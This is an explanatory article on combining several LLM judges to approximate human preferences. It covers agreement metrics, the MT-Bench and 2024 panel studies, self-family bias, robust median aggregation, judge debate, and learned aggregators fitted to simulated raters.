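# Using several learned judges to approximate human preferences

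## Human ratings, automatic judges and measures of agreement

Many requests to a language model have no single right answer, so a common test of an output is whether people prefer it to the alternatives. Because asking people is slow and expensive, developers also use other language models as raters. Some combine several models' ratings into one score meant to match how people would have rated the output. Researchers disagree about how well this works and how best to combine the ratings.

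### What people's ratings are for

The most visible use of human ratings is comparing models. On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, a visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes feed a public ranking that every major AI lab uses, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer site that does the same for data analysis. The site collected 2,038 votes on 12 models and ranked them using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength β and sets the probability that model a beats model b at 1/(1 + e^−(βa − βb)). Claude Opus 5 came first, with fitted odds of about 2.15 to 1 of beating the runner-up, GPT-5.6 Sol.

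Developers also use ratings to train reward models, which learn from human preferences to give any answer a single score. They can then train a language model to produce answers that score well. A third use is routing, or choosing which model answers each prompt. Arena's *Introducing Max* describes a router that uses more than five million votes to send each prompt to the model most likely to handle it well.

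Ratings come as scores (this answer is a 7 out of 10) or as pairwise choices (this answer is better than that one). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while scores can miss small differences between two answers and can shift when the rater changes. Some tasks still need scores. A teacher awarding partial credit gets little help from knowing that one student's proof is better than another's, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists grading and educational feedback among the tasks that require an absolute judgment.

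Human ratings take time and money to collect. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 graduate-level researchers to compare answers. One comparison took 7.3 minutes on average, and 10.4 minutes when both answers came from the same model and so differed less. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters about $35 an hour.

### Judges, panels and aggregators

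A judge is a language model, prompted or trained, that scores an answer or picks the better of two. The prompt can be very short. This one is a condensed rewording of the default pairwise prompt that Zheng and colleagues used:

> Act as an impartial judge. Below are a question and two answers, A and B. Decide which answer serves the user better, looking at helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Ignore the order and length of the answers. Explain your choice briefly, then end with A or B, or with C for a tie.

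In one of their examples, the question was the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. Answer A was $115 and answer B was $295. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90 in its explanation, but wrongly added them up to $295 and voted for B. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 gave when it received only the question. Only the final letter is counted, so a vote based on bad arithmetic counts as much as any other.

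Longer prompts contain a rubric, a set of written instructions on what to assess and what each score means. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) wrote ten rubrics for *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, covering qualities such as clarity, harmlessness and creativity. Their truthfulness rubric describes five bands on a scale from 0 to 4 and caps the score at 0.9 if any core claim is demonstrably false.

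A panel is a group of judges that score the same answers separately. A panel of K judges gives each answer K scores, s₁ to s_K, and an aggregator is a rule f that combines them into one score, f(s₁, …, s_K). The plain average is one example. Another is a function with adjustable weights fitted to data, usually by minimizing the mean squared difference between its output and a target score. The target score is the rating that the aggregator should reproduce, and it comes from people or from a simulation of them.

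The word "learned" can describe either the judges or the rule that combines them. Zheng and colleagues trained a judge by fine-tuning Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes. Sprejer and colleagues trained only the aggregator and left their ten judges unchanged, with fixed prompts. A system can also train both. When a learned system does well, the reason may be better judges or a better way of combining their ratings.

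### The 2023 MT-Bench result

Much of the early confidence in automatic judges comes from one experiment. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to maths, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also judged the answers and agreed with people on over 80% of votes, about as often as people agreed with one another.

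GPT-4's measured agreement with people depends on whether ties count. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times; otherwise the result was recorded as a tie. On the first part of each question, with all ties excluded, GPT-4 and a person agreed on 85% of 859 votes, while two people agreed on 81%. With ties included, there were 1,343 votes, and agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and a person and 63% between two people. The better-known 85% therefore leaves out more than a third of the votes, presumably the harder ones.

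Papers still cite both figures, which come from the same experiment. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites the agreement of over 80% and does not mention ties. Feng and colleagues cite the 63% as a sign that human labels are unreliable.

GPT-4's small lead over people is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is one third, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues explain this in their appendix and give a more useful ceiling. Individual people matched the majority vote 90% of the time with ties excluded, and no judge could have agreed with individual people more often than that. GPT-4's agreement with people also ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality,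 so including more lopsided pairs raises the overall figure.

### Agreement on five answers

Percentage agreement is one way to compare a judge with people, but other measures can rank two judges in the opposite order. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Answer | Human | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 9 | 9 |
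| E | 9 | 10 | 7 |

**Percentage agreement.** Judge 1 never gives the human score, so its exact agreement is 0%. Judge 2 gives it for one of the five answers, C, so its exact agreement is 20%. Exact agreement is a strict standard on a ten-point scale, and some researchers also count near misses. DeShong and colleagues count scores within one level of each other. Scores can also be used to infer which answer in a pair a judge prefers. Five answers make ten pairs. Judge 1 puts all ten in the human order, and Judge 2 does so for all but two, A against B and D against E. The MT-Bench percentages measure this pairwise agreement.

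**Spearman correlation** compares only the order in which two raters place the answers and ignores the scores. Each rater's answers are ranked from 1 to n, and the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks. Judge 1 has the same ranks as the human, so every d is zero and the correlation is 1. Judge 2 has four answers out of place by one rank each, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

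**R²** is the share of variation in the human scores that the judge's scores account for. The human mean is 5.4, and the squared distances of the human scores from that mean add up to 29.2. The squared gaps between Judge 1 and the human add up to 16 + 9 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 39, so its R² is 1 − 39/29.2, or −0.34. Guessing 5.4 every time would give an R² of 0. Judge 1 does worse than that, even though its ranking is perfect, because it squeezes all its scores into the top half of the scale. Judge 2 makes errors of order, but its squared gaps add up to only 16, which gives it an R² of 0.45.

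Judge 1's error is easy to correct with some human scores. Multiplying its scores by 1.7 and subtracting 8.2 raises R² to 0.99. That figure is optimistic because the line was fitted and tested on the same five answers, but the point still holds. Fitting a line to Judge 2's scores in the same way raises R² only to 0.53, because rescaling can't fix the order of answers that the judge ranked wrongly. Interpreting an R² therefore requires knowing whether the scores were rescaled first. A large gain from a learned aggregator may come mostly from this kind of rescaling.

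Scale also matters when judges are averaged without any fitting. A plain average weights the judges equally, but the judge whose scores span a wider range has more influence on the result. Judge 2's scores span seven points and Judge 1's span four, so the mean ranks the answers in the same order as Judge 2, including its errors.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, which is often high when they use few categories. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If a score of 7 or more is a pass, the human passes D and E, and Judge 1 passes everything but A, so they agree on A, D and E, or 60% of the answers. The human passes 40% of answers and Judge 1 passes 80%, so by chance they would agree on 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%. Kappa is therefore 0.16/0.56,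 or about 0.29. Judge 2 passes exactly the answers that the human passes, so its kappa is 1.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes that kappa falls when most answers get the same label. With the pass mark at 3, the human fails only A and Judge 1 fails nothing. They agree on 80% of answers, but kappa is 0 because the agreement expected by chance with a judge that passes everything is also 80%.

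**Krippendorff's alpha** works with any number of raters and can count small disagreements less than large ones. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from pairing all the scores at random. With squared differences as the measure of disagreement, Judge 1 and the human have an observed value of 7.8 and an expected value of about 12.5, so alpha is 0.37. For Judge 2 it is 0.75. Judge 1's use of the scale lowers its alpha, as it does its R².

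Which measure to use depends on the judge's purpose. A leaderboard needs only the correct order, so Judge 1 would work perfectly. A filter that discards answers below some score needs the scale to be right, and Judge 1 would let nearly everything through.

### Current figures

Correcting for chance makes the MT-Bench agreement rates easier to compare. Random voting would produce 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them, so the 85% agreement without ties becomes a kappa of 0.70, and the 66% with ties becomes 0.49. Chance also accounts for some of the agreement between judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in model answers, reports that eight judges gave the same label 73% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.47.

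Judges have become far more capable since 2023, but their agreement with people still varies widely by task. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted factual answers into three grades and matched human annotators on 90% to 93% of them, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.88. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on AI agents for caregivers, a judge matched the human majority on 81% of 400 pairs, with a kappa of 0.64. On DSArena's data analyses, three recent judges matched only 66% to 67% of 500 votes, where random guessing would match half. When Sun and colleagues ranked the 12 models by each judge's votes, the Spearman correlations with the human ranking ranged from 0.46 to 0.64.

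That shortfall cannot all be attributed to the judges, because DSArena has only one vote per comparison and so doesn't show how often a second user would have agreed with the first. When several people rate the same item, they can differ a great deal. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports alphas of 0.50 to 0.75 among people who rated summaries of code, and only 0.23 among people who rated the readability of code. A judge cannot match every rater when the raters disagree, so a fair test of whether judges can replace people has to allow for that disagreement.

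Researchers hold four main views on how to get closer to human ratings. Some favor averaging a panel of different models, hoping that their separate mistakes cancel out. Others would use human ratings to learn how to combine the judges, since some judges deserve more weight than others and most need their scale corrected. A third group holds that judges share biases, such as a bias toward long answers, which averaging won't cancel and which have to be measured and removed. A fourth group would rather find one good judge and spend the remaining money on a sample of human ratings to correct it.

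## The case for averaging a panel of different models

The simplest way to combine several judges is to average their scores, or to take a majority vote if they give verdicts. Supporters point out that every judge has quirks. One model may overrate long answers, and another may underrate informal ones. If models from different developers have different quirks, one judge will often underrate an answer that another overrates, and the average will be closer to the human rating than a typical judge's score. Averaging needs no human ratings, and nobody has to know in advance which judge is best. A few small models can also cost less than one large one.

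### The gain from independent errors

Suppose people would give an answer the score y, and judge i gives it y + eᵢ, where the error eᵢ averages zero and has variance σ². The average of k judges has the error (e₁ + … + e_k)/k. If the errors are independent, their sum has variance kσ², and dividing the sum by k reduces the variance to σ²/k. So if one judge is typically off by 1.5 points, the average of nine is typically off by 0.5. The calculation assumes that each judge's errors average zero, so it does not apply to a bias that all the judges share.

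A weaker guarantee holds even when the errors are not independent. The squared error of the judges' average score equals their mean squared error minus the spread of their scores, which is the mean squared distance of the scores from their average. Suppose people would give an answer a 5 and three judges give it 5, 7 and 9. The judges' squared errors are 0, 4 and 16, which average 6.67, and the spread is 2.67. The average score of 7 has a squared error of 4, which is 6.67 − 2.67. A panel's squared error can therefore never be higher than the average for its members, and it improves on that average most when the members disagree most. It can still be higher than the best member's, as in this example, where one judge was exactly right.

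The corresponding result for votes is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes two options, one of them correct, and voters who each choose correctly with the same probability p, independently of one another. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. A panel of nine needs at least five correct votes, so its chance of being right is the sum of C(9, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ʲ for j from 5 to 9, where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j judges out of nine. With p = 0.68, the panel is right about 87% of the time, compared with 76% for a panel of three.

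The theorem also implies that if independent judges are each right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. Nine independent judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time. When judges predict preferences, the "correct" option is the one that most people prefer. If people prefer the shorter of two answers and each judge tends to pick the longer one, adding judges makes the wrong result more likely.

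Real panels improve accuracy much less than they would if their judges' errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges that averaged about 68% accuracy on a three-way choice, and their majority vote reached only 72% because their errors were correlated. Using models from different developers may not fix this, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make errors independent. Averaging can still help. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), going from one judge to five brought the scores measurably closer to human ones, although adding judges could not correct errors they all shared.

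### The 2024 panel study

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) was the first prominent study of such a panel. The researchers, at Cohere, compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three small models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Newer models have since overtaken all four, so the study is now useful mainly for what it shows about combining judges.

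The judges worked in three settings, which covered six datasets if HotpotQA is counted twice. In the first two, they saw a factual question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The first used questions that need a single search, from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and the second used questions that need several searches, from Bamboogle and HotpotQA. In both, the panel's verdict was the majority vote. In the third setting, judges used a five-point scale to compare models' answers to 500 difficult Chatbot Arena prompts with a baseline model's answers. The panel averaged these scores because three judges choosing among five values often have no majority.

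The table compares the panel with its members and with GPT-4. The first five rows give Cohen's kappa with human annotators. The last row gives the correlation between each judge's ranking of nine models and Chatbot Arena's ranking.

| Dataset | Panel | Average member | Best member | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.763 | 0.736 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.627 |
| TriviaQA | 0.906 | 0.885 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.841 |
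| HotpotQA, one search | 0.867 | 0.840 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.830 |
| HotpotQA, several searches | 0.871 | 0.854 | 0.886 (Command R) | – |
| Bamboogle | 0.896 | 0.876 | 0.898 (Haiku) | – |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.883 (Haiku and GPT-3.5) | 0.817 |

The panel did better than GPT-4 in all four available comparisons, but part of its lead came from the prompt. On Natural Questions, GPT-4's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.627, below the 0.651 of a simple program that searched the answer for the reference text. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was drawing on outside knowledge when it only had to compare two texts. When they told it not to overthink the task, its kappa rose to 0.725. The same prompt lowered GPT-3.5's kappa to 0.509 and the panel's to 0.699, which put GPT-4 ahead of the panel. With the better prompt for each, the panel still led by 0.763 to 0.725.

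The evidence is thin on Chatbot Arena, the only one of the six datasets that concerns preferences. The reported rank correlations imply that, of the 36 possible pairs of the nine models, the panel ranked 32 in the same order as humans did, Haiku alone ranked 31 and GPT-4 ranked 30. The other five datasets test whether an answer matches a reference, which is a narrower task than predicting which answer people will like.

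The study mainly compared the panel with GPT-4, not with the average individual judge as Kohli writes. Its tables also list each member's results, so the panel can be compared with its best single judge. The panel beat its average member on all six datasets but its best member on only three. On the five question-answering datasets, the gaps between the panel and its best member are only 0.002 to 0.015. Each of these datasets has between 316 and 784 human-marked answers, so gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

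The panel's main advantage is that nobody has to pick the best judge for each dataset. The best member also changed from one dataset to another, and someone without human ratings would not have known when to use Haiku and when to use Command R. But using Haiku every time would have worked almost as well. Its average kappa over the five question-answering datasets was 0.853, against 0.861 for the panel, and it would have been cheaper to run alone.

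### Bias toward a judge's own family, and cost

A second reason for using a panel is that judges tend to favor answers from their own model family. For each model that wrote answers, Verga and colleagues compared the share that each judge marked correct with the share that people marked correct. If a judge were equally generous to every model, this gap would stay the same. The panel's gaps varied least across models, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and GPT-3.5's varied most, at 6.1. On Bamboogle, each panel member marked its own answers more generously, relative to people, than any other judge did. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while people ranked it fourth.

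Averaging reduces this bias but does not remove it. If one of three judges adds six points to its own family's answers, the panel's average for those answers rises by two. If all three judges do this, their three families each gain two points, so none gains an advantage over the other two, but all gain one over any family without a judge on the panel. A developer comparing its own model with competitors' would therefore have to consider which families the judges come from.

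*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in a more careful test, using 9,312 pairwise judgments from four open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are good, so the study compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Judges from all four families favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Panels with other mixes of judges produced a different result from a family-balanced panel in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons.

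In the 2024 study, the panel of three models was seven to eight times cheaper to run than GPT-4 Turbo. Running all three cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. A token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The panel was cheaper because its models were small. A panel of three large models would cost about three times as much as one large model.

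### When one judge fails

Averaging works well when each judge's errors scatter around the human rating, but a judge can fail outright. It may refuse to answer or produce text the scoring program cannot read, which the program records as a zero. It may also give almost every answer the top score. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) found that unreadable output was rare on average but common for some judges. Across 13 open models, it affected 0.6% of ratings on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the smallest model failed 33% of the time.

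Their analysis uses a contamination model. Judge i normally gives the right score y plus random noise, but with probability αᵢ it gives a score from some other distribution, which can be anything. If that distribution has the mean μᵢ, the expected average of N judges is

y + (1/N) × Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y).

The model sets no limit on μᵢ, so one faulty judge can pull the average arbitrarily far from y. Averaging over N judges divides that judge's error by N, but an error N times as large cancels the reduction. In practice, the rating scale limits the error. On a scale from 0 to 4, one faulty judge out of three can move the average by at most 4/3 of a point, unless a parsing error lets through a number outside the scale.

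Acharya and colleagues propose replacing the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. If each judge gives one score, this is the ordinary median. If each judge scores several qualities, its scores are the coordinates of a point. The calculation starts at the mean. Each step weights every judge by 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate, and the weighted average becomes the new estimate, until the estimate stops changing. Judges far from the others end up with little weight.

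Suppose people would give an answer 3.5 for helpfulness and 3.5 for accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 4. Judge A gives it 4 and 3, judge B gives it 3 and 4, and judge C is stuck at 0 and 0. The mean is 2.33 for both qualities. To find the geometric median, we start at the mean and weight each judge by the inverse of its distance from the current estimate. Judges A and B are each 1.80 away and judge C is 3.30 away, so their weights are 0.56, 0.56 and 0.30, and the weighted average is 2.75 for both qualities. Repeating these steps gives 3.01, then 3.13, and the estimate settles at 3.21. If a parsing error turned judge C's scores into −100 and −100, the mean would drop to −31, while the geometric median would stay at 3.21. The ordinary median of each quality would also work here, giving 3 and 3.

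The benefit depends on what the scores are for. If judge C gave every answer a zero, the mean would still rank the answers in the same order as judges A and B alone, because every average would shrink by the same proportion, so a leaderboard would be unaffected. The order becomes less reliable when a judge fails on only some answers. The geometric median can handle one bad judge out of three, but not two.

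To test the method, Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters and formed several panels of three. Two of their benchmarks, HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3, have human ratings or preferences, while the third, UltraFeedback, has GPT-4 ratings. The researchers replaced up to half of the judges' scores with bad ones and measured the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight.

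The results depended heavily on the type of bad score:

- **Far outside the scale.** On HelpSteer 2, with 40% of scores replaced, the mean had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median about 9.2. That is a 540-fold improvement, but an error of 9.2 is still useless on a scale from 0 to 4. At that rate, at least two of the three judges are bad on 35% of answers. A simple check for impossible scores would have caught most of these failures.
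- **Random extremes.** Here each quality received either the lowest or the highest possible score at random. With 30% of scores replaced, a panel of small models had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The largest single judge, with the same share of its scores replaced, had an error of 1.55.
- **All zeros, or scores reversed.** The two methods stayed within about 0.3 of each other.

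Plain averaging was slightly better than the median in a control where the replacement scores were reference ratings plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. Such noise doesn't systematically raise or lower scores, so every score carries useful information, and the mean uses all of it. With three judges whose errors are normally distributed, the variance of the median is about 0.45σ², compared with 0.33σ² for the mean. Both methods became more accurate as noisy scores replaced real ones, which suggests that the real judges' errors were larger than the noise.

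When no scores were replaced, the geometric median's error was typically 0.9% higher than the mean's and at worst 6.4% higher. Acharya and colleagues consider this a small increase to accept for protection against bad scores, and they recommend the geometric median as the default. Because they inserted the bad scores themselves, their experiments do not show how often that protection would be needed. They name a large test on naturally occurring failures as the most important next step. A program can handle some failures more simply by leaving out any judge whose output it cannot read, as the researchers did in their runs without replacements. The geometric median is more useful against readable scores that are badly wrong. Like the mean, it does not use human ratings to learn which judges deserve more weight.

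### Judges that discuss before voting

The models in some panels discuss an answer before voting. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave copies of one model different roles, such as critic or psychologist, and had them read one another's comments before giving a verdict. On 80 questions, discussion raised agreement with people from 53.8% to 60.0% for GPT-3.5 (five more questions) and from 61.3% to 63.8% for GPT-4 (two more). Giving every copy the same role removed the gain, and longer discussions did not help.

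Later tests of debate were less favorable. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the benefit of debate to the majority vote at the end, though its experiments covered question answering and reasoning, not judging. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) reports that a debate modeled on ChatEval amplified the judges' biases. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from different developers judge whether computer programs were correct. Among the 291 programs with usable verdicts throughout, one round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% followed the majority the judge had just seen. Much of the convergence also occurred when judges reconsidered without seeing the others' verdicts.

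When the seven judges first voted independently on all 600 programs, the majority was right 65.3% of the time when they split four to three and 85.5% of the time otherwise, so a close split was a useful warning sign. Discussion removed that sign, because after three rounds every wrong verdict that remained was unanimous. Shu recommends carrying out any outside check before the judges see one another's verdicts.

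## The case for learning the combination, tested on simulated raters

A plain average treats all judges alike, although they may use the scale differently and measure qualities that people care about to different degrees. Someone asking for the dose of a medicine cares more about whether the answer is true than creative. Supporters of learned aggregators want to use a sample of answers with target scores to estimate how each judge uses the scale and how much people care about the quality it measures.

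Sprejer and colleagues tested this idea in October 2025 with ten judges. They had no human ratings, so they used a language model to play 14 kinds of people and provide the target scores. The best function they fitted accounted for 58% of the variation in these simulated ratings, compared with 50% for a simple average. More than half of that gain came from correcting the scale. Whether the rest would hold for real people depends on how well a model can imitate them.

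### Ten judges and 14 simulated raters

Each item in the study is a prompt with one answer. Fitting an aggregator means choosing the function f of the judges' scores s₁ to s_K that comes closest to the target score y, by average squared error over n training items:

(1/n) × Σ (f(s₁, …, s_K) − y)².

The function takes only the scores as input, so it makes the same prediction for any two answers with the same ten scores, however different their texts are.

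Each judge gave a score from 0 to 4 for one of ten qualities: truthfulness, harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty, explanatory depth, instruction following, clarity, conciseness, logical consistency and creativity. The researchers wrote the rubrics to keep these qualities separate. For example, they instructed the truthfulness judge to ignore tone and usefulness, and the helpfulness judge to ignore accuracy. A practical answer with a false claim can therefore score high for helpfulness and low for truthfulness, and the aggregator determines how much each score counts.

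The target scores came from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. It played a professor, a CEO, a parent, a student, a data scientist, a therapist, a child aged 8 to 12, an ethicist, a privacy advocate, a skeptic, an engineer, a novelist, a non-native English speaker and a lawyer. Each role came with a one-sentence description. The CEO, for example, likes brevity, practical solutions and clear action items. The model was prompted to follow its own taste and return a whole number from 0 to 10, with at most two sentences of explanation.

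The researchers took 2,000 prompts and answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, using 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. For the main results, they appear to have picked one simulated rater at random for each answer. An appendix describes the target as the mean of all the raters, but they also report that mean as a separate condition, with a higher R².

### The two aggregators

A generalized additive model, or GAM, gives each judge its own curve and adds up the results:

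f(s₁, …, s₁₀) = g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂) + … + g₁₀(s₁₀).

Each g is a spline, a smooth curve made of several overlapping pieces, here 5 to 10 per judge. A penalty on sharp bends keeps the curves from following noise in the training data. Linear regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Because each judge has its own curve, anyone can plot it to see how that judge's score affects the prediction.

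A small example with three judges shows how this works. The curve values below are invented.

| Judge's score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness curve | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Conciseness curve | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Harmlessness curve | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Suppose a long but accurate answer scores 3 for truthfulness, 1 for conciseness and 4 for harmlessness. The model predicts a rating of 3.5 + 1.5 + 2.2 = 7.2. For a short answer with serious errors that scores 1, 3 and 4, the model predicts 0.5 + 3.0 + 2.2 = 5.7. The plain average gives both answers the same score, 2.67, or 6.7 after conversion to a ten-point scale.

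The other aggregator is a small neural network with one hidden layer:

f(s) = W₂ × ReLU(W₁s + b₁) + b₂.

Here s is the list of ten scores. W₁ and b₁ turn it into between 32 and 128 weighted sums, ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero, and W₂ and b₂ combine the results into one number. This lets one judge's score change the effect of another's, which a GAM of this kind cannot do. Suppose one of the sums is truthfulness plus conciseness minus 4. For an answer with a truthfulness score of 3, raising conciseness from 1 to 3 raises this sum from 0 to 2. For a mostly false answer with a truthfulness score of 1, the same change raises the sum from −2 to 0, which is zero after ReLU in both cases, so the added conciseness has no effect through this sum.

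### How much learning adds

| Method | What the target scores determine | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge, rescaled to 0–10 | Which judge to use | 0.353 |
| Mean of the ten judges, rescaled to 0–10 | Nothing | 0.498 |
| Linear regression on a single input, the mean | A slope and an intercept | 0.544 |
| GAM | A curve for each judge | 0.575 |
| Neural network | All the network's weights | 0.578 |

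Sprejer and colleagues describe the improvement over the mean as about 15%. For the network, the gain in R² is 0.080. The rescaled mean uses a fixed conversion, in effect multiplying by 2.5. The linear regression replaces that conversion with a fitted slope and intercept but still weights the ten judges equally, and this alone adds 0.046. Treating the judges separately adds another 0.031 with the GAM and 0.034 with the network. So about 57% of the network's gain comes from putting the average on the right scale, which takes only two fitted numbers and therefore needs far fewer ratings than fitting ten curves.

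The remaining 0.03 combines the effects of weighting the judges differently and fitting curves to their scores. A judge may need a larger weight because people care more about the quality it scores or because it uses a narrow part of the scale. A linear regression on the ten separate scores would have shown how much the weights contribute without the curves, but the researchers ran regressions only on the mean and on the best single judge. They also report no error bars. With 400 test answers, the difference of 0.003 between the GAM and the network is meaningless, and confirming the gain of 0.03 over the fitted line would require repeated splits of the data.

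The best single judge's low score doesn't show that a panel beats one good judge. Each judge in this panel was prompted to score one quality and ignore others, so none was designed to predict an overall rating. A fairer comparison would be a strong model prompted to give the answer an overall score. The researchers acknowledge that powerful single judges and other stronger baselines could narrow the gap.

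### Why the hackathon version showed a larger gain

The study grew out of a 48-hour hackathon. José Faustino, one of the four participants, described that version in a July 2025 blog post. The team used 10,000 prompts and answers from UltraFeedback and 8 simulated raters. A network with 16 hidden units reached an R² of 0.57, the GAM 0.56 and the plain mean 0.24, so learning the combination seemed to more than double the R².

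The mean probably scored low because the judges and the simulated raters used different scales. The judges scored answers from 0 to 4, while the raters scored them from 0 to 10, and the post defines the baseline as the plain mean of the judges' scores without mentioning a conversion. A mean that cannot go above 4 misses a rating of 9 by at least 5 points, even if it ranks every answer correctly. When the team later rescaled the mean, its R² rose to 0.498, while the R² of the learned aggregators, which correct the scale automatically, hardly changed.

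The published numbers don't fully settle the matter. The mean's average squared error was 5.36, so on average it could have been at most 2.3 points (the square root of 5.36) below the raters' scores. If the team used the raw 0-to-4 mean, the raters' average must have been 6.3 or less. That is possible, but the data and some of the judges also changed between the versions, which may explain part of the difference.

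How much learning appears to help depends heavily on the baseline. The network leads the hackathon's mean by 0.33, the rescaled mean by 0.08 and the mean with a fitted line by 0.03. The absolute errors are also still large. The hackathon network's mean squared error of 3.06 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.7 points on the ten-point scale.

### Why averaging the raters raises R²

Sprejer and colleagues then changed the target scores and fitted the GAM again.

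| Target score | R² of the GAM |
|---|---|
| One simulated rater, chosen at random for each answer | 0.575 |
| GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback | 0.625 |
| Always the child | 0.442 |
| Always the student | 0.693 |
| Mean of all 14 simulated raters | 0.695 |

The mean of all 14 raters is easier to predict because it averages out their differences. Suppose the professor gives a dry but rigorous proof a 9 and the child gives it a 3. The judges' scores are the same for both, and the aggregator's input doesn't identify the rater. The best available prediction is 6, which is 3 points off for either rater but exactly right if the target is the average of their two ratings.

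The two R² values can also be used to estimate how much these differences matter. A rating can be written as c + d, where c is the mean of the 14 raters for that answer and d is one rater's departure from it. When the rater is random, the judges' scores can't predict d, so the aggregator can only account for variation in c. It accounts for the same amount whether the target is a single rating or the mean. R² is that amount divided by the variation in the target, so the ratio of the two R² values, 0.575/0.695 = 0.83, is the share of variation in single ratings that comes from c. The other 17% comes from differences between the raters. An aggregator that predicted c perfectly would therefore reach an R² of about 0.83 on single ratings.

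Of the 0.425 of the variation that the GAM leaves unexplained, only about 0.17 comes from differences between raters. The other 0.25 is variation in the raters' average that the ten scores, or the functions fitted to them, don't capture. Better judges might recover some of it. This undercuts Sprejer and colleagues' conclusion that the diversity of preferences limits performance more than the quality of the aggregation does.

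A higher R² with averaged ratings also does not mean that the predictions suit anyone better, since the child, for example, still dislikes the proof. The average opinion may be all that matters for a leaderboard, but a system that chooses an answer for one user has to account for that user's taste.

The researchers suggest that the child was harder to predict than the student because its ratings were less consistent. They didn't test this explanation, which would have required having the same simulated rater score the same answers again. The judges may also not measure what the child wants. No judge scores whether an answer is fun, whereas the judges for clarity and explanatory depth match the student's preference for clear, step-by-step explanations.

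One of the paper's appendices is hard to reconcile with these results. It gives a correlation of 0.62 between the judges' mean score and the randomly chosen raters' scores. The R² of a fitted line is the square of the correlation, so the line should have reached about 0.38, not 0.544. For GPT-4's ratings, the correlation is 0.89, which implies an R² of 0.79, well above the GAM's 0.625. The figures may come from different samples, but the researchers don't explain the discrepancy.

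### Which judges mattered

A GAM is attractive partly because it shows which judges drive its predictions. Sprejer and colleagues ranked the judges by influence across 20 training runs with slightly different settings. Truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency ranked highest every time, followed closely by creativity and helpfulness. Honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth ranked lowest.

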